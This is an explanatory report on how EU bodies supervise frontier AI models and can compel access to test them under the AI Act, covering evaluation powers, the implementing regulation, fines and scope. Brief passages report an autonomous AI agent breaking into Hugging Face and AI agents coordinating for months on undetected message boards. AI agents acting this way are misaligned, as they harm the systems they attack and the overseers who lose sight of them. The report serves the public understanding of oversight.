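# European regulators' access to frontier AI models

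## Who supervises frontier models in Europe, and why they need access

The European Commission supervises the makers of the most capable AI models under the European Union's AI Act, which the Commission's page *AI Act* calls the first comprehensive legal framework on AI worldwide. Yet in the spring of 2026 the Commission could not test Claude Mythos Preview, the model at the centre of that year's cybersecurity debate. The American company Anthropic had released it only to selected partners because of its skill at finding flaws in software. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic by May and still could not say whether it would get access, while the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body, had already tested the model directly.

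Timing is part of the reason. The Act's duties for companies like Anthropic began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the Commission could therefore ask for access but not order it. The other reason is that the Act divides work among several European bodies, only some of which can compel a company to act.

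### The models and companies concerned

The Act separates AI models from AI systems, and different authorities supervise the two. A model is the trained component at the core of a product. The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions that a model becomes a system once somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. A chatbot, for example, is a system that contains a language model, which generates its replies.

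*Article 3* of the Act, which the Commission publishes online, defines a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many other products. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A provider is the company, person or public body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. Placing on the market means making the model available in the EU for the first time. The Act's scope provisions cover providers outside the EU, including companies in California, as well as those inside it, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current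 text.

Providers of a smaller group of models, GPAI models with systemic risk, have extra duties. This is the nearest legal category to "frontier model", the industry's phrase for the most advanced models of the day, which the Act does not define. Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of GPAI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The threshold therefore rises as the field advances. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale through the products that others build on the model. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European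 Commission lists the main dangers as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

*Article 51* avoids the need for a full investigation of every model by presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication; a computer performing a billion billion every second would need about 116 days to reach the threshold. The figure remains in the text as amended in July 2026, though the Commission can change it by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A provider can count training computation before anyone has tested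 the model, but regulators need other evidence to establish what the model can do.

That evidence comes from model evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, and what a determined user can make it do. Access here means being able to run these tests on the model itself. The simplest form is black-box access, in which the tester sends inputs and reads outputs, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Deeper access can include the model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine the model's behaviour.

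### The timetable

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Since 2 August 2025, every provider of a GPAI model has had to draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used in training, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. They must evaluate their models themselves and protect them against cyberattack, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is one way for them to show that they comply.

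Nobody could enforce these duties for the first year. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to investigate providers, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

A few days earlier, the EU had amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), generally called the AI Omnibus. Its best-known effect was to delay the rules for high-risk AI systems. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), these rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems such as those companies use in recruitment or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices. The legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation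 of supervisory structures in the member states.

This does not postpone the rules on frontier models, because the Act treats "high risk" and "systemic risk" as separate categories. It classes a system as high-risk by its intended use, and a model as carrying systemic risk by its capabilities and reach. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* (2026) compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft, and a model with systemic risk to a jet engine that could go into many different machines. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out while the amendments were still under negotiation that the delay would not directly affect the Commission's powers over GPAI providers, and those powers began on the original date.

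### Who can compel, who can advise and who can test

Six bodies have some part in the supervision of frontier models or of the products that contain them.

| Body | What it is | Role | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Part of the European Commission | Supervises GPAI providers and can evaluate their models | Can compel, through the Commission's powers to demand documents and access, order measures and fine |
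| AI Board | One representative per member state | Advises the Commission and member states | Advises only |
| Scientific panel | 60 independent experts | Warns of systemic risks and advises on classification and testing methods | Advises; can ask the Commission to demand information |
| ENISA | The EU's cybersecurity agency | Advises on cybersecurity and tests models that companies agree to share | Cannot compel under the AI Act |
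| Joint Research Centre (JRC) | The Commission's in-house science service | Provides research and helps to run the scientific panel's secretariat | No power of its own under the AI Act |
| Market surveillance authorities | National enforcement bodies | Enforce the Act for most AI systems in their countries | Can compel within that field, but do not supervise GPAI models |

Article 3 of the AI Act defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission, and every reference to the Office in the Act counts as a reference to the Commission. The Office's demands therefore carry the Commission's authority, including the power to fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

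Member states take part through the AI Board. Under *Article 65*, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in its guide to the Act, the AI Office attends the Board's meetings but does not vote. The Board's tasks under *Article 66* include advising on the enforcement of the GPAI rules. The AI Office must consult the Board before evaluating a model, but the evaluation article does not give the Board a veto.

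The Commission announced the members of the new scientific panel on 1 June 2026, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), for two-year terms. The panel's strongest instrument is the qualified alert, a formal warning about a model that can lead the AI Office to open an evaluation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of the members for an alert, which on a panel of 60 means 31 votes. To obtain information from a provider, the panel member in charge of a task needs the support of at least a third of the members, and the AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. In both cases, the final decision rests with the AI Office. Individual members may get closer to a model, since the Commission can appoint independent experts, from the panel or elsewhere, to carry out an evaluation on its behalf.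 Members may not be employed by an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

ENISA, by contrast, has had a frontier model to test but has no power under the AI Act to insist on one. Anthropic gave it access to a later model, Mythos 5, by September 2026. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that this followed months of negotiation. The agreement did not include the newest version, Mythos 5.1. The access was voluntary. It came after the Commission's enforcement powers had begun, but the Commission credited "constructive engagement" with the company and did not mention a legal order.

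National market surveillance authorities supervise AI systems, with two large exceptions set out by the European Commission. The AI Office enforces the rules for systems whose provider also makes the underlying GPAI model, and for systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. The AI Office would therefore supervise an assistant that OpenAI builds on its own model, while a national authority would normally supervise one that a small software company builds on the same model. The national authority may find that the behaviour it is investigating originates in a model it does not supervise. It can ask the scientific panel for help. How much it can do alone depends partly on its resources, and in August 2026 the Commission was still reminding member states to designate their authorities properly and fund them adequately.

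### Documents and access to the model

The Act gives regulators separate powers to obtain information from a model's provider and to test the model. Article 91 lets the Commission formally request the documentation that providers must keep and anything else it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model, with access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", when the information it has gathered is insufficient to assess compliance or when it is investigating systemic risks. A request for information must mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and a request for access must mention the fines for failing to provide access.

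The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) divides them into two sets. One went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content. The other concerned safety and security, and included questions about independent external evaluations of models and monitoring after release. The AI Office can learn from the replies who tested a model and what they found, but the replies do not give it access to query the model directly.

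In an invented example, a provider reports that its model completed three of ten simulated break-ins to a computer network. Even if the figure is accurate, the regulator can't interpret it without knowing how many attempts the model had at each exercise, which tools it could use, whether its safeguards were on, and whether the company tested the version it later released. The result also depends on elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability through better prompts, tools, more computing time or further training. Weak elicitation produces a low score that looks reassuring. The regulator can ask about all of this in writing, but with access it can also repeat the exercises with more attempts, add a new one that the company didn't think of, and give the same test to a competitor's model so that the results are comparable.

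A company's documents are also limited to what the company knows. In July 2026, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for AI developers. Soares describes this as the first reported case of an autonomous agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation. OpenAI later disclosed, according to Business Standard, that AI agents had been coordinating for months beforehand on undetected message boards. A request for information during those months would not have revealed this activity, because the company had not noticed it. It is far from clear that outside testers would have noticed it either, since a short series of test questions does not reproduce months of activity by agents at work.

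Access to a model is a poor substitute for documents. A provider has usually worked with its model for longer than any outside evaluator will, and its records cover matters that outsiders can hardly reconstruct from the model's answers, such as logged incidents or who inside the company can reach the weights. An evaluator without these records may waste scarce time repeating the company's tests, or conclude that a model is harmless when the tests failed to bring out its capabilities. Under the Act, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards before requesting access, so that it can learn where its own tests would add most.

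European bodies also want access for reasons other than checking compliance. A model that finds software flaws can help a cybersecurity agency fix them before attackers use them, which was Anthropic's stated purpose in sharing Mythos with selected institutions. That work may reveal little about whether the provider has met its legal duties, so ENISA's access does not automatically serve the AI Office's needs. When OpenAI offered the Commission its GPT-5.5 Cyber model in May 2026, the Commission had not yet decided whether the model should go to ENISA, the AI Office or another department. Each additional recipient also increases the risk that a dangerous capability will leak. The Decoder reported that when a journalist asked how the Commission would guard against this, its spokesperson promised the necessary precautions but gave no details.

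## How the Commission can compel access

When OpenAI offered the Commission its GPT-5.5 Cyber model in May 2026, the company could have withdrawn the offer without any penalty under the AI Act. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to order a provider to open a model for testing, provided it follows a set procedure. Articles 90 to 93 and Article 101 of the Act set out the main steps, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the details. An implementing regulation is secondary law that sets out how the Commission will use an existing power. It cannot create new powers, and companies cited that limit when they objected to parts of the draft. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, so the Commission had the power to demand access for eight days before it had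 detailed rules for using it.

### From informal talks to a formal request

The AI Office normally starts by talking to the company. Since August 2025 it has held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers of the most advanced models, and it intends to keep these as its "first tool of choice", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The formal powers are for when dialogue is not enough. Starting with dialogue is a policy, not a legal requirement, so the Commission could go straight to a formal request if it distrusted a company.

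Under Article 91, the Commission can formally request the documentation required by Article 53, which applies to all GPAI models, and by Article 55, which adds duties for models with systemic risk. The European Commission's current text of Article 91 requires the request to state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information needed and set a deadline. A company's lawyers may answer for it, but the company remains responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading.

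The AI Office may open a structured dialogue with a provider before requesting access to a model, information or corrective measures. BSA (2026), a software industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wanted the dialogue to be compulsory before any access decision, arguing that a company's own tests and records might already answer the Commission's questions. The Commission left it optional. If the dialogue had been compulsory, an unwilling provider could easily have delayed access by disputing whether it was over.

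Outsiders can also prompt the Commission to act. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes a channel through which a company that builds an AI system on another company's GPAI model can complain that the model's provider has broken its duties. A complaint does not decide the matter by itself, but Mondaq notes that a well-supported one could give the AI Office the facts it needs to open an inquiry.

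### The two grounds for an evaluation

Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate any GPAI model to assess compliance, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks. This second ground applies only to models with systemic risk, but the European Commission's text of the article does not require the company's documents to be insufficient.

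That difference matters a good deal for frontier models. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for computer, communications and internet companies, asked the Commission to state that access to a model is a last resort. It cited the insufficiency condition and Article 78, under which authorities may request only the data they strictly need. "Last resort" is a fair description of the compliance ground, but it fits the systemic-risk ground much less well, because the legislators attached no insufficiency condition to it. A provider could therefore receive an access decision on that ground even if its documentation were flawless.

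The duty to consult the AI Board applies on both grounds, and Article 92 sets no deadline for the Board's opinion.

A qualified alert from the scientific panel is one way to start a systemic-risk evaluation. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may issue an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. The second ground lets the panel flag a model that is not yet subject to the stricter duties. The alert must give the provider's point of contact, the facts and the panel's reasons, and it can include information the panel collected on its own initiative.

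Once a majority of the panel has voted for the alert, the panel sends it to the AI Office through a secure interface. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model, request corrective measures or close the alert. If it asks the panel for more information, the alert counts as incomplete until the answer arrives, so the decision could take much longer than two weeks. If the AI Office decides to act, it must first inform the Board. Under the European Commission's rules for the panel, a rapporteur and two contributors are appointed to advise on the measure. The AI Office must decide how to respond to an alert, but it doesn't have to test the model. It can also investigate without an alert, since Article 92 mentions alerts only as a particular example of what may lead to an investigation.

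### What a provider must open

The Commission requests access through a formal decision addressed to the provider. The decision must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, and set a time limit. Under Article 2 of the implementing regulation, it must also specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access.

Article 2 is far more explicit than the Act, which refers to APIs, source code and other technical means. The Commission may ask for the model weights, internal access, and access to the hosting infrastructure. It may also ask to inspect and modify the system's state while a tester is interacting with it. The access may include every level that the provider gives its own employees, and the wording allows the Commission to ask for more.

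The decision can also set minimum technical requirements, including latency (the delay before the model responds) and throughput (the amount of work it can process in a given time). Without such requirements, a provider could formally comply while making a serious test impractical. If the AI Office wanted to run 20,000 attempts at a set of hacking exercises, the test would take about a day and a half at ten attempts a minute, but almost twelve weeks at ten an hour.

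Article 2 covers subtler obstacles by requiring providers to ensure that no technical or other constraint "materially" impedes an appropriate evaluation. An automatic misuse filter is a likely example. An evaluator's questions about nerve agents look much like a criminal's, so the provider's software might suspend the evaluator's account halfway through the test.

In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked for the regulation to expressly cover access both to the version with guardrails and to versions from before the company applied them, because testing only the released version can hide what the underlying model can do. The final text does not mention versions without safeguards. It does require access to all the elements of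 the model needed for the evaluation, and the Commission could argue that this covers them. A provider might reply that the earlier version is a different model which it never placed on the market, and the dispute would then depend on whether the Commission's powers extend to unreleased models.

Industry groups objected to the breadth of the list. CCIA Europe wanted API access to be the preferred method and anything deeper to be an exception. BSA wanted the Commission to remove source code, weights and employee-level access from the list, and to let testers inspect the system's state but not modify it. Its best argument was that governments increasingly expect developers to guard weights closely, and that anyone who obtains a copy can retrain the model for another purpose. BSA also feared that an EU demand would encourage similar demands from governments with weaker security or less respect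 for the rule of law. It proposed controlled API access, joint testing or secure computing environments that leave the weights with the developer.

Uuk supported the full list, partly because a clear text would reduce the risk of long legal battles over what the Commission may ask for. The Commission kept every item. Its main concession was a new sentence requiring the access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", which responds to complaints that the draft had no test of necessity. PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade publication, reported one such complaint from the Dutch business association AI & Partners on the day the March draft appeared. In the same revision, the Commission loosened the reference to employee-level access by adding "but is not limited to". Providers can now argue that a particular request is disproportionate, but no part of a model is off limits in principle.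 Compromise is still possible on the security of weights, because Article 2 does not require the Commission to take a copy away. The Commission could specify in its decision that testers will work on the provider's own hardware.

BSA also raised the problem that providers do not always control the infrastructure their models run on. Many use other companies' cloud services, and once a provider has published a model's weights, strangers may be running it on thousands of machines. BSA asked the Commission to limit infrastructure access to what the provider owns or controls, and to create a separate procedure for approaching hosting companies. The final regulation still refers simply to the infrastructure used for hosting the model, so a provider may receive a demand for access that it has no contractual right to give.

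The most contentious sentence in the draft concerned logging, the records companies routinely keep of who uses a model and what they ask it. The Commission may require a provider to disable any logging that could track its access, to the extent necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Uuk welcomed this because a company that can watch the tests can adapt the model's behaviour to them, for instance by training the next version on the questions the AI Office used.

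CCIA Europe replied that logs are also a security measure, and that disabling them could conflict with the provider's duty under Article 55 to protect its model against cyberattack. BSA pointed out that without logs a provider cannot verify that testers used their access only for the stated purpose. Both groups wanted the power deleted and suggested technical alternatives, such as a controlled testing environment or a logging protocol agreed in advance. The Commission kept the power but dropped the words "and remove", so it can require a provider to disable logging measures but not remove them. The objection is strongest where testers have access to weights, since a theft during the evaluation might leave no trace in the company's records. For ordinary questions sent through an API, there is much less to steal and a better case for keeping the questions secret.

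### Outside experts

Articles 3 and 4 of the implementing regulation give the Commission three ways to appoint the independent experts who may test a model on its behalf. It can publish a call for expressions of interest, and may use the responses to build a standing list from which it can make later appointments without a further selection procedure. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or use a procurement procedure under the EU's financial rules. The pool of suitable evaluators is small, and the choice of procedure will not enlarge it.

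To assess an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, governance, management, staff and resources, previous appointments as an evaluator, and contracts with AI providers over at least the preceding 12 months. The draft referred only to contracts with "the provider", according to PPC Land, but the final text covers contracts with any AI provider, including the one under evaluation. These ties do not automatically disqualify an expert.

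Uuk had asked for considerably more. He compared the draft with the rules of the European Medicines Agency, which looks back three years at experts' employment in the pharmaceutical industry, and those of the European Food Safety Authority, which requires declarations covering five years. He proposed counting research funding, advisory posts and donated computing time as ties, and barring evaluators from working for a GPAI provider for 12 months afterwards. But he also recommended a transitional period until August 2028 in which recent industry employees could become evaluators, because few other people have the skills. The Commission adopted his request for compulsory declarations of interest and a power to dismiss experts who lose their independence, but not his proposed ban on later employment.

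Companies wanted a right to object to an expert. CCIA Europe argued that a provider may know of links to a competitor or past litigation that the Commission has missed. Providers can now submit reasoned observations about an appointed expert, but they cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may end it only if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert fails the legal criteria, and the regulation does not suspend the evaluation in the meantime. CCIA Europe also opposed direct appointments from the scientific panel, because the panel might raise an alert about a model and then supply the people who test it. The Commission kept this route, which is probably its fastest way to appoint experts.

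### Corrective measures and urgent bans

Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the Commission can request three kinds of measure from a provider. It can ask the provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative. If an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, it can ask for measures to reduce that risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

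The second of these powers makes access more important. The Commission can use it only after an evaluation under Article 92, so documents alone are not enough, however alarming they are. Restricting or withdrawing a model need only be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the article requires an evaluation before the Commission can request a better safeguard, but not before it can request a withdrawal. The Commission would still have trouble defending a withdrawal as proportionate if it had never tested the model or tried anything milder.

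A provider can avoid an order by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them legally binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action.

Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures before opening proceedings for a fine if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These measures can include preventing a model from reaching the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one on first examination.

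CCIA Europe argued that this provision is unlawful because the AI Act and the EU's general regulation on market surveillance allow interim measures against AI systems but not against GPAI models, and an implementing regulation cannot extend them to models. It asked the Commission to delete the provision, or at least to give providers a hearing first and require evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk. Uuk defended the power as essential to product safety law. He wanted the Commission to extend it to the period after proceedings open and to confirm that it covers models already in use.

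The Commission made none of these changes. It could argue that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model, so Article 5(3) only lets it use earlier a power the legislators had approved. CCIA Europe's objection is still serious, because a ban before any hearing goes considerably further than a power to "request" measures. The first company to receive such an order would have strong reason to challenge it in court.

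### Fines and the right to reply

Under *Article 101* of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider for infringing the Act, failing to answer a request for information, giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, failing to carry out a requested measure, or failing to give access for an evaluation. In each case, it must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

If *T* is the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, in euros, the ceiling is:

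maximum fine = the larger of 0.03 × *T* and 15,000,000

Three percent of turnover equals €15 million when turnover is €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the ceiling is €600 million. For one with a turnover of €300 million, 3 percent would be €9 million, so the ceiling is €15 million, or 5 percent of turnover. The ceiling is therefore proportionally higher for small providers. It is proportionally lower for fast-growing ones, because it is based on the previous year's turnover. If a company's turnover rises from €10 billion one year to €30 billion the next, its ceiling in the second year is €300 million, or 1 percent of that year's turnover.

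These are ceilings, and the Commission must set the actual amount according to the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. It must also take into account any commitments the provider has made under Article 93 or a code of practice.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must open proceedings, send the provider its preliminary findings and allow it to respond. Companies aimed much of their criticism at this stage.

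| Point | Draft of March 2026 | Request during the consultation | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | CCIA Europe: at least four weeks, up to two months in complex cases | At least 21 days |
| Length of the answer | 50 pages, plus annexes of evidence | CCIA Europe: exceptions for complex cases | 50 pages, plus annexes of evidence |
| Oral hearing | None | BSA: a hearing on request and an independent arbiter | None |
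| Reopening a closed case | "At any time" | CCIA Europe: only for significant new evidence | Allowed on an open-ended list of grounds, without the words "at any time" |
| Sharing live data through an API | The Commission chooses the method | CCIA Europe: consult the provider | The Commission chooses, and may invite proposals first |
| Publication of findings | None | Uuk: redacted summaries of each evaluation | None |

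The extra week is the table's clearest gain for companies. Their complaint about the page limit looks weaker given the regulation's annex, which allows up to 4,700 characters a page, or 235,000 in all, and does not count annexes that merely supply evidence. The lack of an oral hearing matters more. As BSA pointed out, companies can ask for one in EU competition cases, and a dispute over whether a test brought out a model's real abilities may be hard to settle in writing.

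Article 101 and the implementing regulation both mention periodic penalty payments, which would grow for as long as a company refused to comply. Uuk observed that neither text sets out the grounds, procedure or maximum amount for these payments, although the EU's two main laws on online platforms do. He asked the Commission to add these rules, but the final regulation does not include them. A company that refuses access therefore faces a single fine at the end of a procedure, which gives it less reason to comply early than a payment that rises every day would.

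### The first requests, August 2026

The Commission first used these powers in late August 2026, when it sent its two sets of requests for information, one on training content and one on safety and security. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers, dates the requests to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, which must be too late because two news outlets had reported the requests by 26 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* adds that providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their duties under Article 55.

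Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described those questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how companies protect their models, physically and digitally, against theft by people or by an AI. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with outside safety recommendations.

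A Commission spokesman said the requests had gone to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The Commission has not named them. Virkkunen confirmed only that they included some developers of the most advanced models, and that others were left out because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. A company may therefore have been left out because it had cooperated. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they had received a request.

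The consequences for a company that ignored its letter are not entirely clear. According to Mätzler, the requests were titled "Simple request for information". For certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises, Mondaq explains, a company must answer a request issued by formal decision but not a simple request. Article 91 draws no such distinction for GPAI models, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with any request under Article 91. Euractiv nevertheless reported that the Commission would send a second request if the first went unanswered, and would fine the company only if it ignored that one too. The Commission seems to have chosen a gentler procedure than the Act requires.

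By early December 2026, the Commission appears to have compelled companies to supply documents but not to have taken any decision under Article 92 requiring access to a model. Mondaq's account of the August requests treated model evaluations as still to come, and on 2 December Mätzler was still analysing those requests as the AI Office's first move. ENISA gained access to Mythos 5 through negotiation. The Commission could have taken an access decision without announcing it, because the implementing regulation does not require it to announce such decisions or publish the results of an evaluation.

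### Where the procedure can be slowed

The requirement that the Commission's information be insufficient gives a provider its first opportunity for delay. The provider can answer each request with a large amount of material, then argue that the Commission has not finished reading it or that one more question would have resolved the matter. Fines for incomplete or misleading answers discourage outright obstruction but do little against a company that sends too much. The Commission can avoid this argument only for GPAI models with systemic risk, by relying on the systemic-risk ground.

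The Commission sets the deadline for a provider to give access, and the Act specifies no minimum or maximum period. A provider may ask for more time before the deadline expires. Under Article 13 of the implementing regulation, the Commission has to consider whether the request is well substantiated and whether an extension would harm the investigation. Genuine technical work, such as building a secure environment in which testers can examine weights, could justify a few more weeks. When companies replace their models quickly, even a short extension can leave regulators testing an outdated one. ENISA negotiated with Anthropic for months, and the resulting agreement left out the newest version of Mythos.

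A provider can't use a hearing to postpone an access decision, because the right to reply to preliminary findings belongs to the procedure for fines. AI & Partners complained about this, arguing that companies should be able to contest the terms of access before they have to comply. The hearing does cause delay once a company has refused access and the Commission wants to fine it. The provider then has at least three weeks to respond and can ask to see the Commission's file. Its outside lawyers and technical experts may view unredacted documents under special terms. They have a week to request further disclosure, which can lead to further objections from whoever supplied the documents.

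Articles 91 to 93 do not let the Commission take access by force. Mondaq notes that the AI Office can inspect premises and interview people in cases about the AI systems it supervises, but the three articles on models contain no equivalent. If a provider refuses access, the Commission can fine it, restrict the model or go to court, but none of these gives testers access to the model.

Court challenges could cause the longest delays. Under the EU treaties, a lawsuit does not automatically suspend the decision being challenged, so a provider would have to persuade the judges to suspend it. The provider would have a much better chance if the Commission had demanded weights or source code, because a later judgment could not undo their disclosure. Access through an API is harder to present as irreparable harm. The Commission might therefore get a limited test sooner by requesting only API access,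 and it could adopt a second decision if the results justified deeper access.

Companies that appeal against fines take a risk, since the Court of Justice may increase a fine as well as reduce or cancel it. A provider also cannot easily escape a fine by waiting. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose one, and each investigative step, including a request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years. Time spent in court does not count. CCIA Europe had asked for the period to pause at each step and then resume, which would have shortened it considerably. The long limitation period lets the Commission punish a refusal years later, but a fine at that point would be of little use to anyone who needed to test the model at the time of the refusal.

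The pace depends largely on the Commission. Before the powers began, researchers and civil-society groups urged its leaders in a letter to use the new tools "with confidence and resolve", Soares reported. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, expected the first three to six months to shape how the powers were used for years. The Commission also faced opposing pressure. After it fined Google €890 million under a different law, President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened severe consequences. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office would maintain a constructive dialogue with providers. Four months after the powers began, the office was known to have used only dialogue and written questions.

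## Which models the powers reach

The Commission can address an access decision only to the provider of a GPAI model. A company becomes a provider only by placing a model on the EU market, so a developer that keeps a model out of the EU can argue that the Commission has no power to test it, however dangerous the model is. Developers can also cite the Act's exclusion for models still in research or development.

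Which models the powers reach depends largely on what counts as making a model available in the EU. Under Article 3(10), a company does this when it supplies the model in the course of business, whether or not it charges, for distribution or use on the EU market. The European Commission explains how it interprets this definition in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission will base its enforcement on these guidelines, although they do not bind companies and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

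### Models on general sale

Nobody seriously disputes that the Act covers a model sold openly in the EU. The guidelines list the usual routes to market, including an API, a download, a cloud service, a chatbot on a website and a mobile app. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm summary, notes that the draft did not consistently mention the EU market in these examples, but the final version always does. A launch in the United States alone therefore does not bring a model under the Act.

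The powers also reach models that a company sells only as part of a finished product. Under recital 97, an explanatory paragraph at the start of the Act, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system on the market has placed the model on the market too. If a developer supplies a model to a firm outside the EU, and that firm builds it into a product for European customers, the Commission also treats the developer as the model's provider, unless the developer has clearly ruled out use in the EU.

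### Models offered only to selected partners

The definition sets no minimum number of customers and does not require a public launch. One of the European Commission's examples is a model copied onto "a customer's own infrastructure", which suggests that a single European customer is enough. If a developer gave one bank in Frankfurt access for its daily work, the Commission would have a good case that this met the definition, even if nobody else in Europe could buy the model.

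An American partner with European offices is a harder case. Suppose the partner signs its contract in California and the model runs on servers in Virginia, but some of the engineers who use it work in Dublin. The developer could say that it supplied the model in the United States and that the customer chose where to use it. The Commission could reply that the developer knew about the Dublin office and supplied the model for use there too. It could also argue that the partner had built the model into an internal tool and put that tool into service in the EU, which under the guidelines counts as placing the model on the EU market.

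The developer might instead call the limited release a research preview and rely on the research exclusion. That argument weakens once partners use the model to repair their own commercial software, because that is ordinary business use.

Anthropic released Mythos Preview to vetted partners, and it is unclear whether this placed the model on the EU market. Mondaq presented the restricted release as a way of complying with the Act, since staged access and vetted users are among the recommended methods of reducing systemic risk. This assumes that the Act applied. The Decoder reported that a Commission spokesperson avoided the question when a journalist asked in May 2026 whether the Commission had requested access. ENISA later obtained Mythos 5 by agreement, so neither side had to argue about whether the Act applied.

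### Models used only inside the developer

Companies often use their most capable models internally before they sell them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, according to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal analysis from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Pistillo also cites a 2026 report by METR, an American evaluation group, which found that companies' internal models were about two months ahead of public ones on average.

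The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face made the legal question urgent. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that OpenAI's technical report identified an "internal-only research model" as having the broadest confirmed role in the incident.

Recital 97 exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others, and if the use does not affect people's rights. The law firm Weil concludes that internal use is generally outside the Act if both conditions hold. Andrš warns companies not to assume that internal use is out of scope. These positions are close, because a frontier developer may struggle to meet the conditions. For example, the guidelines don't address whether an internal model that writes much of the code for the company's chatbot is essential to providing the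 chatbot.

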